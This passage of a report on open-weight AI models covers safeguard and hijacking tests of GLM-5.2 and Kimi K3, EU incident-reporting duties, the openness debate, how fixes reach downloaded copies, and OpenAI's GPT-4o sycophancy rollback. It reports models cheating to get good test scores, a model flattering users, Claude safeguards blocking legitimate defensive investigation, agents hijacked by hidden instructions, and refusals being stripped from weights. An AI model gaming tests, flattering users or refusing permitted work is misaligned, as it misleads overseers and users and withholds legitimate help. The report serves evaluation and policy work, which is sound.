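| Answering sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions, with and without jailbreaks | Answered more than the US models, but less than other Chinese models |
| Following an attacker's instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents | Four malicious tasks, using the best of 31 public attacks | Never hijacked |

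GLM-5.2 refused plainly malicious requests but not similar work that CAISI presented as technical tasks. CAISI tested only ten such tasks, so the true refusal rate for them could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Whether the model should refuse them is also debatable, because people who defend software do much of the same work. The hijacking result is encouraging, but automated attacks designed for GLM-5.2 worked better than the public ones, and it resisted them less well than the closed US models did.

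CAISI tested only the original weights and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on misuse, because anyone who hosts the model can remove its refusals.

UK AISI and CAISI published results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 before the weights came out. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

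The institutes also ran K3 in a simulated company network with no active defenders, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work.

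Private testers have found weaknesses in both open and closed models, though open-weight models generally did worse. The start-up Gray Swan tests how easily hidden instructions can take over an agent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised an open-weight NVIDIA model 94.3% of the time and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. Another test measured how often models cheat to get a good score. Open-weight models were among the worst, but Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash also cheated in 62.8% of cases.

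No developer of these open-weight models appears to have said publicly that it changed a later version because of an institute's findings. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 may have contributed to Z.ai's decision to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights, but Z.ai attributed the delay to the new model's own hacking skill. Moonshot had little time to retrain K3 because the model's assessment appeared only four days before the planned release of its weights.

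Repeating the same tests on each new version of a model would show whether its safeguards are improving. But the US institute, now called CAISI, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The institute has no permanent director, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### Duties under EU law

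The EU's AI Act requires some developers to monitor their models after release. The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. Openly licensed models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they have systemic risk.

A common estimate of training compute is

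C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A model like GLM-5.3, which uses 39 billion parameters per token, would reach the threshold after about 43 trillion tokens. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. Even at full speed, that comes to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The strictest rules may therefore not cover gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model with perhaps the best-documented safety testing.

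Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with adversarial methods, and reduce the risks they find. They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly causes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

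The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report:

| Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

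The reporting deadline runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved. If someone uses a downloaded model in an attack and investigators never identify the model, the provider has nothing to report. A provider that learned less about how people used its model would have fewer incidents to report. The code limits this problem by requiring providers to monitor their models after release. Suitable methods include reporting channels for users, rewards for finding faults, and searches of public forums and software repositories. When choosing safeguards, signatories must also consider how they distribute the model and whether the safeguards would withstand fine-tuning.

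A provider can also search Hugging Face for copies modified to remove refusals and try newly published attacks on its own copy of the weights. Its licence can require commercial hosts to report misuse. These methods don't show what private users do with the model on their own computers. Someone who removes a model's refusals will rarely take over the provider's duties, because the Commission's guidelines generally treat a modifier as a new provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute.

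### The dispute over openness

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. According to CBS News, they argued that these models help defenders and let people find and fix vulnerabilities. Some signatories have a commercial interest in keeping open-weight models legal. NVIDIA, for example, sells the chips that people need to run their own models. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, didn't sign.

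There is good evidence that open weights can help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, Hugging Face tried to reverse-engineer the attack. Safeguards on Claude models misclassified this work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate.

Outsiders can also study a model more thoroughly when they have its weights. Ye and C. needed gpt-oss-20b's internal activations to check their explanation, and their finding may also help developers of closed models. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai for access.

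The main counterargument is that finding a failure doesn't repair the copies people already have. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. The near-zero refusal rate that Wallace and colleagues reported supports his claim for skilled attackers, and people without those skills can often download a copy that someone else has altered. Refusals still matter for ordinary customers of a hosting service, who can't change the weights.

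Publishing a prompt that gets around an open-weight model's safeguards gives little help to attackers who can remove the model's refusals altogether, even though the developer can't correct every copy. It can help a host's customers misuse the model until the host installs a filter.

Whether a fix works depends largely on whether the person running the model wants it. A company whose agent obeys hidden instructions in emails has good reason to install a safer version, so it helps to have many people looking for failures like this. But someone who wants help with an attack will keep the old version, so the developer's last real chance to prevent that misuse is before it publishes the weights.

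Supporters of openness argue that withholding a model achieves little if people can already download a similar one. OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss. But if each new model is just 5% more capable than the best one already available, ten releases increase capability by 63%, even though each developer can truthfully say its own model changed little. K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 in the simulated attack, and the two models launched only a month apart.

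Some proposals try to keep the benefits of openness while limiting the risk. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests that American laboratories regularly release open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations, in return for legal protection to cooperate on security. This plan would need evaluators who test models against retraining as well as clever prompts, and who publish enough of their results for others to check. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points.

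## How fixes reach copies already downloaded

Developers can't update copies of a model that others have downloaded, so people whose agents keep failing don't receive a fix automatically. How far a fix spreads depends largely on what it changes and how many people have to act.

### Four kinds of fix

A workaround changes the prompt or the sampling settings and leaves the files unchanged. In *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (2026), a model with 20 billion parameters repeated stock phrases more than 300 times in a single answer, and the researchers countered this with a repetition penalty of 1.2. A penalty this strong takes a minute to apply but can cause errors elsewhere. In the earlier example of a repeated variable name, it would raise the wrong token's chance from 1% to 22%.

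Editing a template or configuration file takes very little work and can have a large effect. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested two compressed copies of the coding model deepseek-coder-6.7B that came without a chat template. The copies solved 16 and 18 of 164 programming tasks. With the model's own instruction format, the same copies solved 98 and 101.

An engine patch changes the inference software, so it affects every model that runs on that engine and may break a model that worked before. Some patches also need new model files. In 2024, llama.cpp's developers found that older files lacked a field specifying how to split text before tokenizing it. Without the field, the engine uses a default that is wrong "in almost all cases". Upgrading llama.cpp doesn't add the field, so someone has to convert the model again.

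Two years later, Patodiya checked 305 model versions in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, and found that 26 still lacked the field. Twelve of these were versions of deepseek-coder-1.3B, which solved at most 6 of 15 easy tasks. The other 14 worked, so the missing field may not explain the poor scores.

Releasing a new checkpoint is the fix that takes the most work. DeepSeek took 32 days to replace V3.1 with V3.1-Terminus, which it launched in its app, on its website and in its API simultaneously, according to Vercel. People running their own copies had to download a full set of weights, and those who make compressed copies had to make new ones.

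| Fix | Time to make | Who must act | Who gets it automatically | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workaround | Minutes | Each user, harness or host | Customers of a host that applies it | Worse answers to other prompts |
| Template or configuration file | Hours to days | The developer, then converters, hosts and users | People who always load the newest files | Harnesses and fine-tuned models that depend on the old format |
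| Engine patch | Days to weeks | The engine's developers, then everyone who runs it | Customers of hosts that upgrade | Faults in other models on the same engine |
| New checkpoint | Days to months | The developer, then everyone with a copy | Customers of the developer's endpoint | New behaviour anywhere |

The times are approximate, and finding a fault can take longer than fixing it. Z.ai took weeks to find the timing errors that damaged GLM-5's cache.

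### One template correction on its way to users

Google's repair to the Gemma 4 template shows how many people may have to act. After Google merged it on July 15, 2026, anyone who downloaded the official files got the new template, as did programs that check Hugging Face for the newest version when they start.

Many companies prevent such changes by pinning the model to one revision. Every change to a Hugging Face repository has its own identifier, called a commit hash, and an engineer can tell the software to load only the revision with a given hash. Pinning protects a working service from unexpected changes, but it also keeps the old template in use until someone changes the pin.

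Compressed copies need their own update. llama.cpp and Ollama use the GGUF format, which stores the chat template in the same file as the weights. Unsloth's Daniel Han added an official template update to the company's GGUF conversion of the 31-billion-parameter model on July 18, according to a copy of the change list on a Palo Alto Networks site. If this was Google's July 15 repair, it reached the conversion only three days later.

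Unsloth's users then had to download the model file again, as *Critical Unsloth Gemma-4 Chat Template Updates for Tool Calling* advised after one template update. At 4 bits per parameter, the file is at least 15.5 GB and takes about 20 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second, although the template is only about 19 kB. It is quicker to have llama.cpp's server load a separate template file that overrides the one inside the GGUF, an option shown in the instructions for *buun-Qwen3.6-chat_template*. A script can also rewrite the template inside the file without quantizing the weights again.

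Other copies get a fix only if someone notices that they need it. In *Sync chat_template.jinja with upstream*, the Hugging Face user bmbrowning offered to copy Google's template into another organization's Gemma 4 repository, then closed the proposal because it duplicated an earlier one that was still pending.

Fine-tuned descendants are harder to correct. In *fix*, Snider Cladius Maximus copied Google's repair into a separate repository, adding 121 lines to the template and removing 40. Whether that helps depends on how the descendant was trained. Unsloth's *Troubleshooting & FAQs* warns that a fine-tuned model has to run with the template used in its training, and says a wrong template is the most common reason for poor results after a model moves to another program. If a descendant was trained on conversations that contain the old template's mistakes, the corrected template gives it unfamiliar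 input. Its maintainer should test both templates and may have to retrain it.

The program that runs the model can also ignore the template in the GGUF file. A user reported in *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* that a compressed Gemma 4 model behaved oddly in Ollama. The model's page showed the full template, but Hugging Face's connection to Ollama supplied a short generic one, with places only for a system prompt, a user prompt and a reply. For people who download the model this way, correcting the template in the file has no effect.

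A user with the right template also needs compatible software. The Hugging Face page of fixed Qwen templates gives separate instructions for several programs. For vLLM, it recommends one tool-call parser for current releases and another for older ones. Someone who installs the new template but keeps the wrong parser may conclude that the fix failed.

Delays add up along this chain. Suppose a converter, a host and a harness each have an 80% chance of installing a correction within a month, independently of one another. A user who depends on all three then has a 51% chance (0.8³) of getting the correction within that month.

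### How to tell which version is running

A model's name isn't enough to identify its version. On a private machine, the user can look up the commit hash of the downloaded repository, or extract the template from a GGUF and compare it with the developer's current file. Checking what the program loaded also helps. Ollama, for example, has a command that displays the template it uses for a model.

Customers of a host can't see its files, but many hosts report how many tokens each prompt contained. To check which template a host uses, a customer can write a conversation that the old and new templates turn into different numbers of tokens, count both on their own computer, and compare the results with the host's figure. If the host adds a hidden system prompt, the customer can send a second conversation that both templates treat alike and compare the difference between the host's two counts with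 the difference each template would produce. This works because the hidden prompt adds the same number of tokens to both counts.

Known faults are also a good way to test which version of a template a host is using. Gemma's old template accepted tool arguments as a string, while the new one stops with an error, so an error suggests the host has the new version. A successful request is only weak evidence of the old version, because the host's server may convert the string before it reaches the template.

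None of this works well when a new checkpoint has the same template and tokenizer. In that case, the customer needs the statistical tests that compare a host's answers with a reference model's.

### What researchers have measured

No one has directly measured how quickly template corrections reach users. Several studies cover parts of the process, and most suggest that updates spread slowly.

The longest of these, *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), scanned daily for Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach. It found 152,137 addresses between February 2025 and February 2026. For each of five security fixes, the researchers waited until the end of the scan and rechecked the addresses that had been running an older version. Only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. The rest, between about a third and two-thirds, still ran a version without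 the fix.

The share of servers without one fix from 2025 fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. A release from 2024 was still the most common version over the whole year.

These numbers probably exaggerate how rarely people upgrade. Cloud companies reassign addresses, so a server that moved and upgraded would count as one departure and one arrival. People who leave a server open to the whole internet are also likely to be careless about updates. But these were security fixes, which people have more reason to install than a correction to a chat template.

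Updates also move slowly between the sites where developers publish them, often GitHub for code and Hugging Face for model files. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared activity on the two sites for 325 families of models. Changes on GitHub appeared on Hugging Face after an average of 15.82 days. In the most common pattern, covering 39.4% of families, activity on the two sites barely overlapped, and it often continued on one after stopping on the other. The study matched the timing and subject of changes but didn't trace individual fixes, so the average is only a rough guide to how long a correction takes.

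Many repositories hardly change after their creation. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that 71% of models had fewer than five commits. Most models on the site have few users, though, so the figure may not hold for popular ones.

Popular files can stay broken too. Patodiya found seven versions in Ollama's library that solved at most six of the 164 programming tasks, and downloaded five of those versions again in October 2026. All five were identical to the August copies, and the library's pages had no warning. One of the five also appeared on Hugging Face under three other names, so correcting it in Ollama's library would leave three broken copies on Hugging Face.

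Hugging Face publishes download counts for each repository, not for each revision, so outsiders can't tell how many people downloaded a template before and after a repair. If a developer puts a corrected checkpoint in a new repository, outsiders can compare its downloads with those of the original. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* shows that both the old and new versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were among the most widely adopted large open models, so the old checkpoints evidently stayed in use after their replacements came out.

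Older models also remain popular. Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, had more than 500 million downloads in 2025, according to Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025). That count excludes downloads made more than a year after each release. theCUBE Research reports that downloads in 2026 were concentrated among smaller, older models that companies had already built into their systems. An automated system may download the same model thousands of times, so these figures don't measure the number of users.

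According to theCUBE Research, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Fixing a model's most downloaded copies would therefore help most people who download it from now on, but not those who downloaded it earlier and don't return for the new version.

**Hosts.** Nobody seems to have published a study of how long commercial hosts take to install a fix. Azure fixed its gpt-oss service within days of a public benchmark in August 2025, but that was a very visible failure at a company with plenty of engineers. Researchers who monitor endpoints can detect a change, but to measure the delay they would also have to know which fix the host installed and when that fix became available.

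### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a much easier time withdrawing a faulty update to GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timetable:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI begins to release the update |
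| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes the system prompt that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI used a workaround to limit the damage while it prepared a full repair. Free users got the old model back first and paying users later on April 29, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Nobody had to download anything, and OpenAI could be sure the faulty version was gone from ChatGPT. With an open-weight model, the same rollback would have reached only customers using OpenAI's own endpoint.

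The same central control had delivered the fault to everyone. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. ChatGPT's users got the new model whether they wanted it or not. A company with a downloaded model could have stayed on the old version and avoided the problem.

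### What users can do with their own copy

Users who have carefully tested a model benefit from being able to keep that version. A hospital that has checked a model on its own records can keep using exactly those files, try a new checkpoint alongside them for as long as it likes, and return to the old version if the new one is worse. With a closed model, the company that runs it decides how long an old version stays available. But users who pin a version of an open-weight model have to follow news of faults, because pinning blocks good updates as well as bad ones.

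Outsiders can also fix a model before its developer does. One user published a working fix for most of Gemma 4's template faults more than seven weeks before Google did. *GPT-OSS Improved Chat Template* combines fixes from Unsloth and from ggml-org, the group behind llama.cpp, and adds fixes for two other kinds of crash.

Repairs can involve quantizing a model again as well as changing its template. One of the failing files in Ollama's library, a 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, solved none of the 164 tasks. Patodiya quantized the original weights again, this time with an importance matrix, a set of measurements from sample text that shows where rounding errors matter most. The new versions solved 106 to 113 tasks. A volunteer known as bartowski had already published a similar file on Hugging Face that solved 104, so people could get a working copy there while Ollama's library still offered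 the broken one.

But outside diagnoses can be wrong. In the first version of the study, Patodiya reported that Ollama's files were defective conversions. A GitHub user then suggested missing calibration might be the cause. Patodiya rebuilt five of the files from the original weights without calibration, and the weights in all five matched Ollama's exactly. The conversion software had worked as designed, but its method didn't suit those models at such low precision.

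Anyone who installs an outsider's repair also has to trust the outsider. Some developers sign their original weights so users can check that nobody has altered them, but that signature doesn't cover a compressed copy made by someone else. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most popular GGUF repositories. None recorded the full software environment that produced the files, and only 19 named the version of llama.cpp.

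Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce the files in four repositories that gave more detail. The published information wasn't enough to reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files. After they worked out two missing settings, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. If people who convert models recorded these settings, others could check their work. But an exact match only shows that a file was converted as claimed, and Patodiya's five files were useless even though they passed that kind of check.

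### Practices that help

A version number helps only if it changes whenever the model's behaviour does. Hugging Face has no official numbering system for models. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) found 148 naming practices among 52,227 models. Major versions contained 31 changes on average and minor versions 10, but the kinds of change didn't differ significantly between them. Users therefore can't assume that version 1.1 is a small, safe update.

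It would make sense to number the weights and the template separately, so that someone can report a failure in "weights 1.0, template 1.3" and an engineer doesn't have to find out which template was in use. None of these studies tested whether better numbering leads people to update sooner.

The title of Google's July repair lists four subjects, including null values and turn markers, so an engineer can judge whether an agent is affected. Unsloth's change log entry, "Added Gemma official chat template update", doesn't explain why users should download 15 GB again. The best entry would include a short example of the fault, the affected versions, and anything the update might break.

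OpenAI admitted that its release notes for GPT-4o had contained too little information, and promised to describe known limitations even for small updates. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, welcomed this and compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage. DeepSeek similarly named a fault it hadn't yet repaired when it released V3.1-Terminus. Listing known faults lets users avoid them before there is a fix, but we don't know whether it reduces the number of failures.

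**Regression tests from reported failures.** A regression test checks that an old fault hasn't come back. After a team diagnoses a report, it can build one in four steps:

1. Remove everything from the conversation that isn't needed to cause the failure, including personal data.
2. Save the remaining messages, the exact tokens and the settings.
3. Write an automatic check, for example that a tool call parses or that a path contains no Chinese characters.
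4. Run the test on every new checkpoint, template and engine version, along with several reworded copies, so that training on one prompt isn't enough to pass.

Random sampling complicates the last step. If a working model fails each of 200 tests 1% of the time by chance, a full run has an 87% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The team therefore has to repeat failed tests and compare failure rates, or it will soon start ignoring failures.

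It also helps to compare two versions prompt by prompt, because the average score doesn't show which prompts got worse. Suppose a new checkpoint fixes 30 of 1,000 test prompts and breaks 12 that used to work. The total score rises by 1.8 points, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But the 12 new failures may all involve tool calls, which would make the new checkpoint worse for someone who runs an agent.

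The best evidence for quick tests of this kind comes from Patodiya's screen of 15 programming tasks, which takes about 30 seconds per file on one graphics processor. All seven files it flagged were practically useless on the full set of 164 tasks, while none of the 66 files that passed and were tested further were that bad. A library could therefore use such a screen to catch files that hardly work before publishing them.

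The screen is much less useful for milder damage. A 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 13 of the 15 tasks but only 10 of 49 others, while a 4-bit version solved 28 of those 49. Tests can also be faulty. Patodiya's scoring program initially failed every file on one task, although most had given the standard solution. Correcting this reduced the files that needed a closer look from 50 to 39.

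After the rollback, OpenAI began to add sycophancy tests to its release process, applying the same idea to a fault in a model's character. The company's account doesn't include results, so readers can't tell from it how well the tests work.

A developer can reach many customers by telling a few hosting companies about a correction. The notice should name the affected versions and include a test that fails before the update and passes afterwards. OpenAI's compatibility script for gpt-oss could serve as a starting point for the test.

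Notices could also reach some private operators. In Xu and colleagues' data, ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of observations of exposed Ollama servers. The researchers suggest that these companies warn their customers and that Ollama's developers change its defaults, but they didn't test either measure. A developer could test notices by first sending them to a randomly chosen half of the hosts and comparing how soon each group installs the correction.
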